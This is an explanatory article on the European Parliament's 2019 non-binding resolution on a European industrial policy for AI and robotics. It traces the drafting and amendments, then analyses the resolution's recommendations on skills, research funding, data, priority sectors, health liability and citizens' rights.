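# The European Parliament's 2019 resolution on a European industrial policy for artificial intelligence and robotics

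## How the resolution was written and voted, 2017 to February 2019

The European Parliament's *A comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) is a resolution on how the European Union should promote and govern AI and robots. The full Parliament adopted it at a plenary sitting in Strasbourg on 12 February 2019, by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions. It has 37 recitals, opening clauses that give its reasons, and 193 paragraphs, on subjects ranging from 5G networks and crop monitoring to product liability and deepfakes. The Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) led the work. Its rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through committee and plenary, was the British Conservative Ashley Fox.

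The resolution is not legally binding. It came out of an own-initiative report, which a committee writes without a legislative proposal before it. In ordinary EU law-making, the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, and Parliament then amends it together with the Council, where national ministers sit. For an own-initiative report, the committee chooses a subject, members negotiate a text, and plenary votes on it. The President of Parliament then forwards the result to the Council and the Commission, as paragraph 193 instructs, and they decide what to do next. The VPH Institute's *Adopted motion for European Parliament resolution on AI and robotics*, a notice for researchers in computer-based medicine, accurately stated that the Commission "may decide to act on it".

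Parliament has a stronger instrument, which it had used for robots two years earlier. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of all members can formally request a legislative proposal, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. Parliament used this power on 16 February 2017 to ask for a coherent legal framework for robotics, including autonomous systems and "smart autonomous robots". The idea that drew most attention in that resolution was a possible legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated machines. Parliament did not return to that idea in 2019. One member of the environment committee proposed a warning against giving machines any kind of "personality", arguing that it would relieve producers and operators of responsibility, but the final text did not include the warning.

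In a communication of 25 April 2018, the Commission set out its own policy, committing itself to a European approach to AI and promising guidelines. It then appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines. On 7 December 2018 it published a Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, meant to align its work with that of the member states. Commission policy was therefore changing while Fox and his colleagues were writing, and in one place they failed to keep up with the changes.

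### Six months without a lead committee

Parliament agreed in April 2018 that it should produce a report on AI, but work did not begin until October. Fox explained the delay in the plenary debate, recorded verbatim in the European Parliament's *Μια ολοκληρωμένη ευρωπαϊκή βιομηχανική πολιτική για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη και τη ρομποτική* (2019) (the Greek version of the resolution's title). He said members had spent six months arguing over which committee should lead, leaving four months to write the report and bring it to plenary. He called this "a shameful waste of time" and asked Parliament to rethink how it handles such disputes.

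Fox did not name the rivals. Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's procedural data, contains a hint of how the dispute ended. It lists Rule 54 of Parliament's rules as a basis for the procedure. That rule covers subjects that fall almost equally within the remit of two or more committees. Under it, one committee leads, and an "associated" committee gets more say than it would through an ordinary opinion.

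ITRE led, then, and the other political groups appointed shadow rapporteurs, the members who negotiate the text on their group's behalf:

- Algirdas Saudargas for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP)
- Eva Kaili for the Socialists and Democrats (S&D)
- Caroline Nagtegaal for the liberals (ALDE)
- Reinhard Bütikofer for the Greens
- Dario Tamburrano for the Eurosceptic EFDD
- Barbara Kappel for the nationalist ENF

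Fox belonged to the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR). Parltrack lists no shadow rapporteur for GUE/NGL, the radical left group. The sharpest objection in plenary came from that group.

Four more committees gave opinions. Dita Charanzová (ALDE) wrote for the internal market committee, Michał Boni (EPP) for civil liberties, Bolesław Piecha (ECR) for environment and public health, and Mady Delvaux (S&D), rapporteur of the 2017 robotics resolution, for legal affairs. The employment committee is listed without a rapporteur. The resolution cites no opinion from it, although the first eight paragraphs are all about work and training.

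### From 34 paragraphs to 193

Fox's draft was short. The passages that members proposed to amend range from recital A to recital E and from paragraph 1 to paragraph 34. The adopted text is more than five times as long as the draft.

Parltrack lists 466 amendments, apparently 330 in ITRE, 77 in the civil liberties committee and 59 in the environment committee. It lists none for the internal market or legal affairs committees, so the true total may be higher. Four MEPs account for some 70% of the ITRE amendments. Eva Kaili submitted 89 (Parltrack, *89 Amendments of Eva KAILI related to 2018/2088(INI)*), Algirdas Saudargas 70 (Parltrack, *Activities of Algirdas SAUDARGAS related to 2018/2088(INI)*) and Dario Tamburrano 27 (Parltrack, *27 Amendments of Dario TAMBURRANO related to 2018/2088(INI)*). The rapporteur, Ashley Fox, submitted 50 to his own draft (Parltrack, *Activities of Ashley FOX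 related to 2018/2088(INI)*). Fox never explained why he amended it so heavily, but the likeliest reason is timing, as he seems to have put out a thin draft quickly and filled it in afterwards.

Parliament softened some of the draft's bolder statements. In paragraph 5, Fox had welcomed the aim of Japan's Robot Strategy that four out of five patients should opt for robotic care, and called on the Commission to match it. Kaili wanted Europe's different culture taken into account. Saudargas objected that Europeans felt uncomfortable with robots in care, and Fox conceded much the same in his own amendment. In paragraph 83 of the adopted text, Parliament cites a survey on EU citizens' unease and then merely "notes" Japan's ambition. The draft had also put the error rate of diagnosis at 0.5% when doctors work with AI and 3.5% when they work alone. Kaili struck out the figures, and paragraph 73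 now states only that the rate with AI "tends to be significantly lower".

The draft called for data to become "a common good". Fox proposed making it "freely available" instead, while Kaili proposed keeping "a common good" and adding a safeguard for privacy and sensitive data. Paragraph 38 of the final resolution follows Kaili's wording but applies the term only to public data.

The main authors had different interests. Saudargas wrote about languages, computing power and cybersecurity. He wrote the call for Europe to build its own data centres, cloud systems and chips (paragraph 103) and the request that the Commission check whether voluntary ethics guidelines are enough (paragraph 145). Fox added the call for regulatory sandboxes designed for AI, which are supervised trials of new products run with the regulator's cooperation (paragraph 32). He also proposed replacing his own draft's call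 for an ethical charter with a welcome for the guidelines that the High-Level Expert Group was preparing. The resolution contains both the welcome (paragraph 144) and the call for a charter (paragraph 139). Kaili wrote mostly about protecting citizens, but she also wrote the heading and all seven paragraphs of the chapter on agriculture and the food chain.

ITRE amendment 133, which none of these four is known to have written, became paragraph 116. In it, Parliament holds that "a comprehensive law or regulation on AI should be approached with caution" because rules for each sector can be more meaningful for industry. Five years later the EU adopted a comprehensive AI law. The paragraph is also in tension with paragraph 187, on a European regulator for algorithms. Committee members had proposed the two ideas in separate amendments, and the final text contains both.

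### How a task force became an agency

That regulator began as a modest proposal at the end of Fox's draft. In paragraph 34, Fox proposed that the Commission consider setting up an AI task force with technical, ethical and regulatory expertise to support public authorities in the EU and the member states.

Members then sought opposing changes to the paragraph. Fox proposed deleting it (amendment 324) and asking only that the Commission coordinate its AI projects with the member states to avoid "costly double structures" (amendment 327). Kaili proposed expanding the task force into "a task force or a European Oversight Mechanism for AI", which would also guide industry and academia (amendment 325). She also asked for coordination, "possibly under the guidance of the proposed oversight mechanism" (amendment 329), and called on the Commission and the member states to consider a European regulatory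 agency for AI and algorithmic decision-making, with six listed tasks (amendment 330).

The report dropped the task force, as Fox, the rapporteur, had wanted, and also dropped the oversight mechanism. But amendment 329 became paragraph 186 and amendment 330 became paragraph 187, so the report Fox presented included a regulatory agency. All six tasks survived, with small changes of wording such as "enhancing" in place of "facilitating".

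One of those changes, Amendment 330, offers a clue to where the agency came from. It includes a passage on algorithmic impact assessments, which examine, before an automated decision system is used, how it could harm the people it affects. Kaili wrote that the process for private companies could resemble "the one we proposed for the public sector", but none of her other amendments proposes a process for the public sector. The "we" sounds as if it came from a study, most likely the European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019). Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham and colleagues wrote it for Parliament's science and technology panel, STOA, which Kaili chaired at the time.

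The paper by Koene and colleagues fits the amendment well. It offers policy options for accountability in the public sector and then for regulatory oversight and legal liability in the private sector, the order that the phrase in the amendment presupposes. It also reviews a proposal for impact assessments by public authorities and discusses a regulator that could require testing before a product reaches the market. However, Koene and colleagues completed the manuscript in March 2019, a month after the plenary vote, so Kaili or her staff would have had to work from an unfinished version. This is plausible because Kaili chaired the panel that had commissioned the paper, but it remains an inference.

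An editor removed the "we" from the final text. Paragraph 187 now refers to "the one proposed for the public sector", but the resolution still contains no such proposal.

### What Kaili and Tamburrano won and lost

Kaili and Tamburrano put forward the most unusual ideas in the file. The table follows a dozen of them into the adopted text.

| Amendment | Author | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
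| 116 | Kaili | No EU funds for weaponised AI or for companies developing AI consciousness | Paragraph 27 |
| 61 | Kaili | Respect for citizens' right to an offline life | Paragraph 142 |
| 211 | Kaili | Makers of deepfakes must state that the material is not original | Paragraph 178 |
| 56 | Kaili | Penalties for manipulating people's perception through personalised news feeds | Paragraph 10 |
| 49 | Kaili | Limits on behavioural analytics; ethical rules for brain-computer interfaces | Paragraph 146, without the interfaces |
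| 78 | Kaili | Study of a universal basic income | Dropped |
| 293 | Kaili | A "switch-off" button and a recorder of every transaction in AI products | Dropped |
| 311 | Tamburrano | Concern about "emotional surveillance" of workers and citizens | Paragraph 13 |
| 224 | Tamburrano | Concern about foreign firms that use predictive models on EU markets | Paragraph 59 |
| 55 | Tamburrano | Welcome for online platforms for citizen participation | Paragraph 115, without the examples from Reykjavik |
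| 74 | Tamburrano | A minimum citizens' income and a rethink of working hours | Dropped |
| 316 | Tamburrano | Renewed call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons | Dropped |

The committee readily included warnings and requests to the Commission, even quite unusual ones, but was much less willing to propose changes to the welfare state. Another member had submitted the basic income proposal in the same words as Kaili, and Tamburrano, from a different political family, had also submitted an amendment on the question. The resolution contains nothing from any of the three amendments. Paragraph 5 has only a general remark that sharing the gains of AI will require "re-thinking and re-designing labour market policies, social security schemes and taxation".

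The loss on weapons matters less than it may seem, because Tamburrano had asked Parliament to reiterate a call from its resolution of 12 September 2018, and the 2019 text cites that resolution in its opening list. But the 2019 text's own statement on the subject, in paragraph 150, is mild: automated weapons systems "should continue to have a human-in-command approach", which implies that they already have one.

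### Marks of haste

Paragraph 183 of the resolution seems to have been written in autumn 2018 and never updated. In it, the European Parliament welcomes "the upcoming coordinated plan on AI between the Commission and the Member States", although paragraph 182 welcomes the same plan as "published on 7 December 2018". By the day of the plenary vote, the plan had been out for more than nine weeks.

Paragraph 186 still contains Kaili's phrase "proposed oversight mechanism", although amendment 325, which would have proposed the mechanism, was not adopted. The phrase could refer to the agency in the next paragraph, though this is less likely because Kaili's amendments proposed the mechanism and the agency separately.

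Other slips come from pasting the committees' opinions into the main text. Paragraphs of a resolution normally begin with a verb whose subject is Parliament ("Stresses", "Calls on"). Paragraph 76 instead begins "Special attention should be paid to the use of big data in health", as did an amendment in the environment committee. Paragraph 77 opens with "Stresses, however", where the "however" is left over from the environment committee's draft, in which it followed a call for an EU action plan on AI. Paragraph 78, also from the environment committee, welcomes a declaration of cooperation on AI by 24 member states and Norway, but according to paragraph 183, all the member states signed what seems to be the same declaration in April 2018.

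The resolution also repeats itself. The warning that "low-quality, outdated, incomplete or incorrect data" leads to poor predictions and bias appears in paragraphs 39 and 177, and the ranking of citizens comes up in paragraphs 12 and 69. This doesn't change what Parliament asked for, but it makes the text a poor guide to priorities, since a sentence could get in because one member had written it and nobody had time to remove it.

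### Committee, debate and final vote

ITRE adopted the report on 14 January 2019. Fox stressed explainability that day, and Research Professional News quoted him on the need to be "able to understand why AI has arrived at certain decisions". SwissCore's *AI and Robotics Policy Moving forward*, a briefing for Swiss researchers in Brussels, described the vote as a push for the next legislature to take up AI. European elections were due in May, so the sitting Parliament had little time to do more.

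Plenary considered the report on the evening of 11 February as a "short presentation", in which the rapporteur and a few members speak and the Commission replies. Fox said he wanted "a positive report" that would signal Parliament's willingness to adopt the technology. He argued that humanity had needed nearly 200 years to reach the full potential of the steam engine, against great resistance, and that members should not now be "a Parliament of Luddites". In his view, AI would destroy some jobs and create others, so education and training were crucial, and it should augment people rather than just replace them. He expected most of the money to come from private investors and said governments should make their countries attractive to them. He also defended a code of ethics, which he said would encourage good actors and deter bad ones.

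Five members answered, according to the European Parliament's record. Michaela Šojdrová (EPP) worried that member states were starting to write their own laws on autonomous robots and asked for common European rules. Nagtegaal warned that China would lead the world in AI by 2030 if Europe did nothing, and hoped to travel to Strasbourg in a self-driving car by then. Notis Marias, from Fox's group, also wanted an industrial policy to match the United States and China, but said it should serve people rather than the profits of large monopolies. Saudargas admitted that the deadlines had been very short and that some colleagues had doubted whether the report was needed, but said the several hundred amendments had convinced him that it was. He predicted that the next Parliament would return to the subject more than once and would have a good basis to start from.

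João Ferreira, a Portuguese member of GUE/NGL, was the only one to attack the premise. He accepted that AI and robots raise the productivity of human labour and so make higher wages possible. But he argued that in a capitalist economy, owners use the machines to replace some workers and intensify the work of the rest, and the gain goes to profit. He said the same machines would allow a large cut in working time for everybody, with no loss of pay or social benefits, and that the remaining work could be shared out to reduce unemployment.

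In his speech, Fox, the rapporteur, answered the fear of job losses with retraining, but retraining does not settle how the gains are divided. The resolution goes a little further. In paragraph 4 Parliament wants workers "to also enjoy the productivity gains", and in paragraph 5 it wants the gains "broadly shared". It names no means of sharing them beyond consultation and the rethinking of policies already mentioned. Tamburrano's amendment 74, which would at least have raised the question of working hours, had fallen in committee.

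Karmenu Vella replied for the Commission and promised ethics guidelines in early April. Five more members submitted written statements. One of them, the Austrian Social Democrat Eugen Freund, called for effective European regulation of the full range of AI's uses as a matter of the greatest urgency, which was close to the opposite of paragraph 116.

Parliament voted the next day. Agence Europe's *MEPs want artificial intelligence to be 'made in Europe', 'ethical' and 'human-centred'*, a news report, called the text "particularly dense" and the majority comfortable. Of the 671 members who took part, 572 (85%) voted in favour. Support was broad even though the report's authors had disagreed about basic income, weapons and whether AI needed a new body to oversee it. But members were voting on the whole text, so we cannot tell from the result how many of the 572 wanted the agency, the caution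 about a comprehensive law, or both.

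## What it recommends for industry: skills, research, data and priority sectors

The economic half of the resolution starts from a mixed picture of Europe's position. In recital E, the European Parliament says European companies make about a quarter of the world's industrial robots and half of its professional service robots, which do paid work outside factories, for example in hospitals. It concludes that the EU should base its industrial policy on these strengths. In recital AF it admits that Europe lags behind North America and Asia in AI research and patents, yet in paragraph 14 it praises a "world-leading AI research community" with 32% of the world's AI research institutions. These claims can all be true, since a continent may have many institutes that each publish or patent little, but Parliament gives no source for any of them and does not explain how they fit together.

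Parliament uses "calls on", "urges", "asks" and "recommends" to make requests, and "notes" and "recognises" to make remarks that require no action. Phrases like "stresses the need" fall between the two, because they state an aim but leave open who should pursue it. Of the 116 paragraphs on jobs, industry and the internal market, only 25 put a request to a named party: 11 to the Commission, seven to the member states, six to both and one to public authorities in general.

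### Jobs and skills

Parliament expects automation to raise output, replace some jobs and create others (paragraph 1). It leaves most of the response to the member states, which should retrain workers in the industries that automation affects most (paragraph 2), plan the retraining with private companies (paragraph 3) and tackle barriers to employment such as excessive qualifications (paragraph 6). The Commission shares responsibility only for digital skills strategies (paragraph 7). This division fits EU law, which leaves the content of education to national governments. Parliament also wants digital skills, including coding, taught from the early school years through to lifelong learning, but does not specify who should do this (paragraph 8).

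The resolution says companies "must invest in the training and reskilling of their existing workforce" (paragraph 3), but it sets no minimum spending, gives workers no right to training time and asks for no law. It justifies the investment by the companies' own need for skills. That may be enough for a firm that wants to keep its staff, but it does little for people whose employer plans to replace them. Even a well-meaning firm may hold back if it expects rivals to hire the workers it has trained.

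Two amendments recorded by Parltrack would have gone further. Eva Kaili wanted to ask the Commission and the member states to provide for people retraining after losing their jobs. Dario Tamburrano wanted the Commission to analyse how AI would change welfare systems and how European "solidarity mechanisms" would have to adapt. The adopted resolution contains neither request, and paragraph 5, on rethinking social security, does not specify who should do it.

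### Research and EU money

The only large sum in the resolution is the €2.5 billion for AI that the Commission had proposed under the Digital Europe programme for 2021 to 2027. Parliament welcomes the money (paragraph 15) and does not ask for more. It comes to about €360 million a year. In another amendment, Kaili cited a Commission ambition of more than €20 billion a year in public and private AI research and development, and asked for an even faster pace. The programme would provide less than 2% of that amount each year. The final text omits the €20 billion figure, so it has no overall investment target.

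Parliament recognises that most investment comes from private ventures (paragraph 25). It wants EU funding, for example from the European Investment Bank, to share the risk of uncertain projects (paragraph 26). It encourages member states to set up joint centres of excellence and partnerships between industry and research institutes (paragraph 17). It also says Europe "must" devote its next Future and Emerging Technologies flagship, a very large EU research project, to AI, with an emphasis on human-centred and language technologies (paragraph 22).

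In paragraph 21, Parliament states that EU researchers earn "significantly less" than their colleagues in the United States and China, and that this is the primary reason they leave. It calls on the Commission and the member states to attract top talent to European companies, and on the member states to create "attractive conditions", but it does not ask anyone to raise salaries.

Two of Parliament's requests about the results of research are in tension. Parliament recommends in paragraph 28 that the Commission keep the intellectual property from EU-funded research in the EU and in European universities. In paragraph 67, it calls on the Commission to publish as open source any algorithm, tool or technology that the public has funded or co-funded. The two requests are legally compatible, because a university can own the copyright in a program and still release it under an open licence. But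 a company in California could then use the program as freely as one in Munich. If the aim of paragraph 28 was to keep the commercial benefit in Europe, open-source publication would give up much of that benefit. A firm that pays half the cost of a co-funded project may also not want to publish the result.

### The exclusion of "artificial consciousness"

In paragraph 27, Parliament urges the Commission to refuse EU funding for weaponised AI and to exclude "companies that are researching and developing artificial consciousness". It defines neither term and gives no reason for the second exclusion. Kaili's original amendment used the term "AI consciousness", also without defining it.

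Weaponised AI is easier to handle than conscious AI because an official can ask what a product is for, although a program that steers a drone over a wheat field could also steer one over a battlefield. Consciousness is not a purpose, and there is no agreed test for it in machines. An official could exclude any applicant that says it is trying to build a conscious machine. That would be workable, but a company could avoid exclusion by describing the same work differently. The official could instead look for certain features in the system, such as the ability to monitor its own internal states. But engineers build such features for ordinary reasons, for instance so that a robot can detect its own faults, and theorists disagree about which of them are related to consciousness.

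The wording of paragraph 27 causes problems even with a definition. It excludes whole companies rather than individual projects, so a large firm with one small laboratory studying machine consciousness could lose funding for unrelated work on crop monitoring. Universities would seem to be exempt because they are not companies. The word "researching" could also cover scientists who study machine consciousness in order to avoid creating it. The paragraph makes more sense as a statement that Parliament did not want public money spent on conscious machines than as a rule for awarding grants.

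### Data and computing

AI systems that learn from examples need large amounts of data, and Parliament complains that too little of it circulates. It calls on public authorities to make public data a common good (paragraph 38) and asks member states to encourage the availability of open data from public bodies and private holders (paragraph 43). It singles out language processing as a field that needs good local data.

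Private data is harder to share. In paragraphs 46 to 50, Parliament says that large amounts are underused, that holders are reluctant to share and that common standards are lacking. It calls for stronger market incentives to share, but does not say what they should be. It also warns that a company would have less reason to pay for collecting data if it had to open that data to competitors.

It also calls for "greater clarity on data ownership rules", without proposing a rule. For example, if a harvester records soil moisture as it crosses a field, the farmer, the manufacturer and the firm that runs the software could each claim the readings. While the law is unclear, all three may prefer not to share them. Kaili had wanted the Commission to oblige online platforms to release data that could serve the common good, but the resolution does not include that request. Parliament kept her more experimental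 idea that the Commission explore rewarding citizens for their data with digital tokens (paragraph 107).

Parliament welcomes the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, a supercomputing body that the Council set up in September 2018 (paragraph 52). It wants this kind of infrastructure open to public and private users "based in the Union and elsewhere", under the least restrictive access rules (paragraph 51). It also calls for European data centres, cloud systems and chips, for the sake of technological independence (paragraph 103). Europe could own the machines and still rent them to outsiders, so paragraphs 51 and 103 do not directly contradict each other, but neither settles who has priority when a European start-up and a foreign company want the same scarce computing time. Paragraph 103 is probably the most expensive request in the resolution, and it includes no budget,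 deadline or named body to carry it out.

### Bringing AI into use

Parliament thinks people must accept AI before companies can sell much of it, so it recommends that the Commission and the member states make credible information about privacy, safety and transparency easier to find (paragraph 31). It also welcomes regulatory sandboxes and sees a need for AI-specific ones (paragraph 32), but does not settle who would run them or whether a firm in a sandbox could depart from existing rules. Kaili had also wanted randomised controlled trials, which would have compared a new policy with the old one on randomly chosen groups, but these are not in the final text.

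Parliament's clearest request on uptake is that member states lead as "primary responsible users and buyers of AI technology" and adapt their rules on public data accordingly (paragraph 66). It reasons that adoption by public bodies can encourage other industries to follow (paragraph 64). A government contract also gives a young company income and a customer it can mention to other buyers, though Parliament reserves no share of contracts for small firms.

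To help small firms, the resolution calls on the Commission to promote digital innovation hubs without adding layers of administration (paragraph 109). These hubs are local centres that help businesses try out new technology. Under paragraph 112, the EU should also have to assess how new legislation would affect AI's technological development. Paragraph 113 warns that AI increases the leverage of large early adopters, so competition policy has to include monitoring for new distortions.

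Several clauses aim at a single European market. Under mutual recognition, a product sold lawfully in one member state can generally be sold in the others, and Parliament wants this to work for robots too (paragraph 118). It calls on the Commission to find out which rules need updating (paragraph 119) and to work with European and international bodies on common technical standards (paragraph 122). It wants one set of EU rules for self-driving cars and civilian drones because some member states were already writing their own (paragraph 120). It also insists that policy encourage all kinds of AI, "not only deep learning systems", which need huge amounts of data (paragraph 117).

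### The seven priority sectors

The chapter on priority sectors takes up 53 paragraphs, of which 11 contain a request to a named party.

| Sector | Paragraphs | Requests | Main content of the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sector | 61–69 | 3 | Member states to lead as buyers; Commission to publish publicly funded tools and protect citizens from ranking |
| Health | 70–83 | 4 | Commission to review device rules and liability; more funding; campaigns on the benefits of robots |
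| Energy | 84–88 | 1 | Commission and member states to improve cybersecurity |
| Transport | 89–92 | 0 | None to a named party |
| Agriculture and food | 93–99 | 0 | None |
| Cybersecurity | 100–108 | 2 | Commission to coordinate efforts and explore blockchain (shared digital ledgers) |
| Small and medium-sized firms | 109–113 | 1 | Commission to promote innovation hubs |

The agriculture chapter contains only observations, such as that AI can predict famine, monitor crops and reduce waste. In the energy chapter, Parliament notes that suppliers can move from scheduled preventive maintenance to predictive maintenance, which uses data to spot parts that are about to fail. On transport, it notes that self-driving vehicles will shift liability from the driver to the manufacturer and force insurers to rethink how they price risk (paragraph 91). It also notes that voice controls in vehicles work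 in only a handful of European languages. On cybersecurity, it believes that the EU's cybersecurity agency should prepare an action plan for AI (paragraph 102).

### Health: liability, implants and a misleading statistic

Health gets the most space and the most specific demands. In paragraph 78, Parliament calls for more public and private funding and asks the Commission and member states to consider common European training for medical staff. In paragraph 74, it insists that the use of health data must not obstruct anyone's access to social protection or insurance.

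Paragraph 77 addresses who is liable when AI contributes to harm. Suppose a program reads a scan as clear but the doctor suspects a tumour. If the doctor overrules the program and is wrong, they can't cite its result in their defence, as they could if they had wrongly followed it. Fear of being sued could push doctors to agree with the program even when their own judgement is better, which would defeat the purpose of keeping them involved. Parliament calls on the Commission to propose changes, if necessary, to establish how to divide liability between the doctor, the maker and the hospital, but does not suggest a division itself.

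The clause combines two amendments from the environment committee. One, in Parltrack's procedure file, aimed to protect professional discretion and prevent "defensive medicine", in which doctors choose the legally safest course. The other, from the Socialist Elena Gentile, sought a new framework that would "ease the position for the patient" who suffers harm, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Elena GENTILE related to 2018/2088(INI)*. Parliament kept the protection for doctors but dropped the one for patients. Paragraph 77 therefore does not help patients who cannot tell whether the doctor, the software or the hospital caused their injury, and who may have to pursue all three.

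In paragraph 75, Parliament says that people with AI in an implanted medical device should have the right to inspect and modify the device's source code. The case for inspection is fairly strong, since a person whose heartbeat depends on a program has good reason to have an expert check it for flaws, particularly if the manufacturer has gone out of business. Modification is riskier, because regulators approve a device with particular software, and a wearer who changes that software has a device that nobody has tested. If it then fails, the maker will blame the wearer, who is not among the three liable parties listed in paragraph 77.

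Access to code may also reveal less than the wearer hopes. The behaviour of a system that has learned from data depends largely on numbers set during training, and Parliament notes in paragraph 166 that disclosing code would not explain the machine-learning process. In paragraph 169 it adds that revealing code would discourage companies from research. It makes no exception there for implants and does not try to reconcile the two positions.

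Paragraph 73's claim about diagnosis no longer includes the draft's error rates, 0.5% with AI and 3.5% without, but a footnote cites the OECD's Digital Economy Outlook 2017. *Artificial intelligence* (Frantz, 2017), an article by the OECD's deputy secretary-general, gave the same figures as error rates for detecting breast cancer. They had appeared a year earlier in the US National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which cited the original study.

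That study is Wang, Khosla and colleagues (2016), *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer*. The researchers had entered a competition to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The organisers supplied 400 digital slides of lymph node tissue, 270 for training the software and 130 for testing it. One pathologist also examined the test slides. The researchers then combined the pathologist's predictions with the software's mathematically, so the result does not show how a doctor would decide after consulting an AI system.

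Wang and colleagues derived the percentages from the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen slide with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen slide without it. The pathologist scored 0.9664, the software 0.925 and the two combined 0.9948. Subtracting the pathologist's score and the combined score from 1 gives 3.4% and 0.52%, which the researchers called error rates. These figures measure how often a reader would rank such a pair the wrong way round, not the share of patients who receive a wrong diagnosis. That share depends on how suspicious a slide must look before the doctor calls it cancer, and on how common cancer is among the patients.

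In the experiment, the software was worse than the pathologist but tended to make different mistakes, so each could compensate for the other. That finding was useful, but one pathologist and 130 slides could not support a statement about diagnosis in general, and Kaili was right to strike out the figures. Later evidence from actual practice is better. In Sweden's MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, which reported its full screening results in 2025, radiologists with AI support found 29% more breast cancers than radiologists reading scans in the standard way.

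### Priorities without a ranking

In paragraph 60, Parliament stresses that public support should focus on strategic sectors where EU industry has the greatest opportunities to lead the world and which bring added value in the general public interest. The official summary, *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*, lists seven examples: government, hospitals, power, transport, food, digital security and small firms, though small firms exist in every industry. Parliament does not test the seven against its two conditions, rank them or give them budgets, so the list offers little help to a ministry that can fund only one large programme.

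Manufacturing has no chapter, although recital E lists industrial robots among the strengths that the whole policy should build on. The chapters reflect the interests of the committees and members who contributed to the text more than they reflect the two conditions.

Paragraph 60 attaches no sums, which is reasonable because a non-binding resolution cannot allocate funds. It can only guide the Commission and the member states, which have to set the amounts in budgets and programmes. But the resolution also does not rank its priorities, and putting health before agriculture or chips before chatbots requires no spending power. Parliament made that kind of choice in paragraph 22, when it asked for the next research flagship to go to AI.

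## What it recommends on law, ethics and oversight

The European Parliament asks for strong protections but is cautious about the kind of comprehensive law that could provide them (paragraph 116). It is cautious because AI ranges from simple automation to "general artificial intelligence", and because it believes rules for each sector can be broad enough while still being detailed enough to be useful to industry.

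### The caution about a comprehensive law

Parltrack lists no author for amendment 133, the source of paragraph 116. A member who proposes several new paragraphs at one place in a draft letters them in order, so amendment 133, labelled 8a, is probably the first in a series of eight that ends at 8h. The series also includes the remark on "broadly shared" gains (paragraph 5) and the warning about the leverage of big early adopters (paragraph 113). If one member wrote all eight, the caution in paragraph 116 did not come from someone who opposed regulation in general.

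There is a good case for regulating AI by sector rather than through one general law. A milking robot and a program that screens job applications may share techniques, but the robot can crush a hand and the program can discriminate. A law that covers both has to use broad phrases like "appropriate accuracy", and somebody must then work out what they require of each product. Regulators of medical devices or aircraft already know their fields. If a general law were added to the existing rules, a maker of medical software might have to prove the same thing twice.

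Sector rules leave gaps. Recruitment has no product regulator, and a chatbot can answer a medical question and then one about tax law. Parliament also relies on horizontal law, which covers every sector, in some areas. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to hospitals and shops alike, and in paragraph 136 Parliament wants a "horizontal" approach to intellectual property in robotics. Sector rules seem the better choice for technical requirements, but they are a poor choice for the rights of the people affected, who need much the same remedy whether a program has wrongly refused them a loan or a job. Parliament later called on the Commission to regulate AI "in a comprehensive way", as Parltrack records.

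The 2019 resolution left open the possibility of a general law on AI. Members left out an amendment by Eva Kaili that called a regulatory framework based on ethical principles "essential", but recital AJ mentions the need for "a robust legal and ethical framework", and paragraphs 127 and 128 set conditions for any future EU law on AI. Meanwhile, the Commission should regularly check whether existing laws are still suitable (paragraph 114).

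### Rights around a decision

In paragraph 153, Parliament calls for a right to know, a right of appeal and a right to redress when organisations use AI for decisions that may harm a person or carry a significant risk to their rights or freedom. The draft had only a right of appeal. Ashley Fox, the rapporteur, limited this right to risky or harmful decisions, as Parltrack shows, and another member added redress.

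Paragraph 153 would reach further than the GDPR, whose Article 22 covers decisions made solely by automated means. If a bank clerk signs off on a refusal that a program recommended, the bank can argue that a human decided. That would not matter under paragraph 153, because the bank still used AI for the decision. But Parliament does not specify who would hear the appeal, or whether that person could overrule the program.

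Under paragraph 154, nobody should deploy an algorithm in a decision-making system without first carrying out an algorithmic impact assessment, unless the algorithm clearly has "no significant impact on the life of individuals". If there is doubt, the organisation has to do the assessment. But the organisation that wants to avoid the work will usually be the one that judges whether the impact is significant. According to Parltrack, Kaili's version of the clause would also have encouraged certification and made it mandatory in some sectors. For decision-making algorithms, the final text mentions certification only as one possible means of accountability (paragraph 170).

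AI must also be "clearly identified in interactions with users" (paragraph 175). An amendment in Parltrack's file would have gone further by offering people an "easily identifiable alternative" where a machine had replaced a human. Parliament kept its opening remark about technology needing a transition period (paragraph 29) but dropped the alternative, so callers would learn that they are talking to a machine without being able to insist on a person.

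The resolution recommends that the Commission ensure that anyone who makes a deepfake states that it is not original (paragraph 178). This helps with advertisers and film studios, which have reputations to protect, but a fraudster who imitates a company director's voice will not add a label. The paragraph puts no duty on the platforms that spread deepfakes and makes no exception for satire or fiction.

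### Ranking, emotional surveillance and news feeds

Parliament objects to the ranking of citizens in two paragraphs of the resolution. In paragraph 69, it calls on the Commission to guarantee protection from AI ranking systems in public administrations "similar to those planned to be used in China". Paragraph 12 is weaker but is not limited to public bodies. There, Parliament says that citizens should not suffer discrimination because of their ranking and should be entitled to "another chance". This wording allows ranking and restricts only its consequences. For example, a landlord could still score tenants, provided that one bad year did not permanently exclude a family.

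Parliament expresses "great concern" about "emotional surveillance", which monitors the mental state of workers or citizens to raise productivity or keep society stable. It calls such programmes inherently at odds with European values (paragraph 13) but does not ask for a ban.

Paragraph 10, by contrast, demands penalties when personalised content leads to "negative feelings and distortion of the perception of reality" that might have bad consequences, for example in elections. The clause does not require intent to mislead, so a platform could be penalised because its software had learned that making people angry keeps them scrolling. Kaili, who wrote it, may have intended this. But a court would have to decide whose perception of migration, one of the paragraph's examples, is distorted, and Parliament also wants any AI framework to protect freedom of expression (paragraph 128).

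### Why publishing the code is not enough

Parliament wants people to be able to understand decisions made with AI, but it does not think publishing the computer code would achieve this. The code would not show a system's biases or how it had learned (paragraph 166). For example, two employers could use programs with identical code, but if one program was trained on fair hiring records and the other on records from a firm that rarely hired women, they would treat the same applicant differently.

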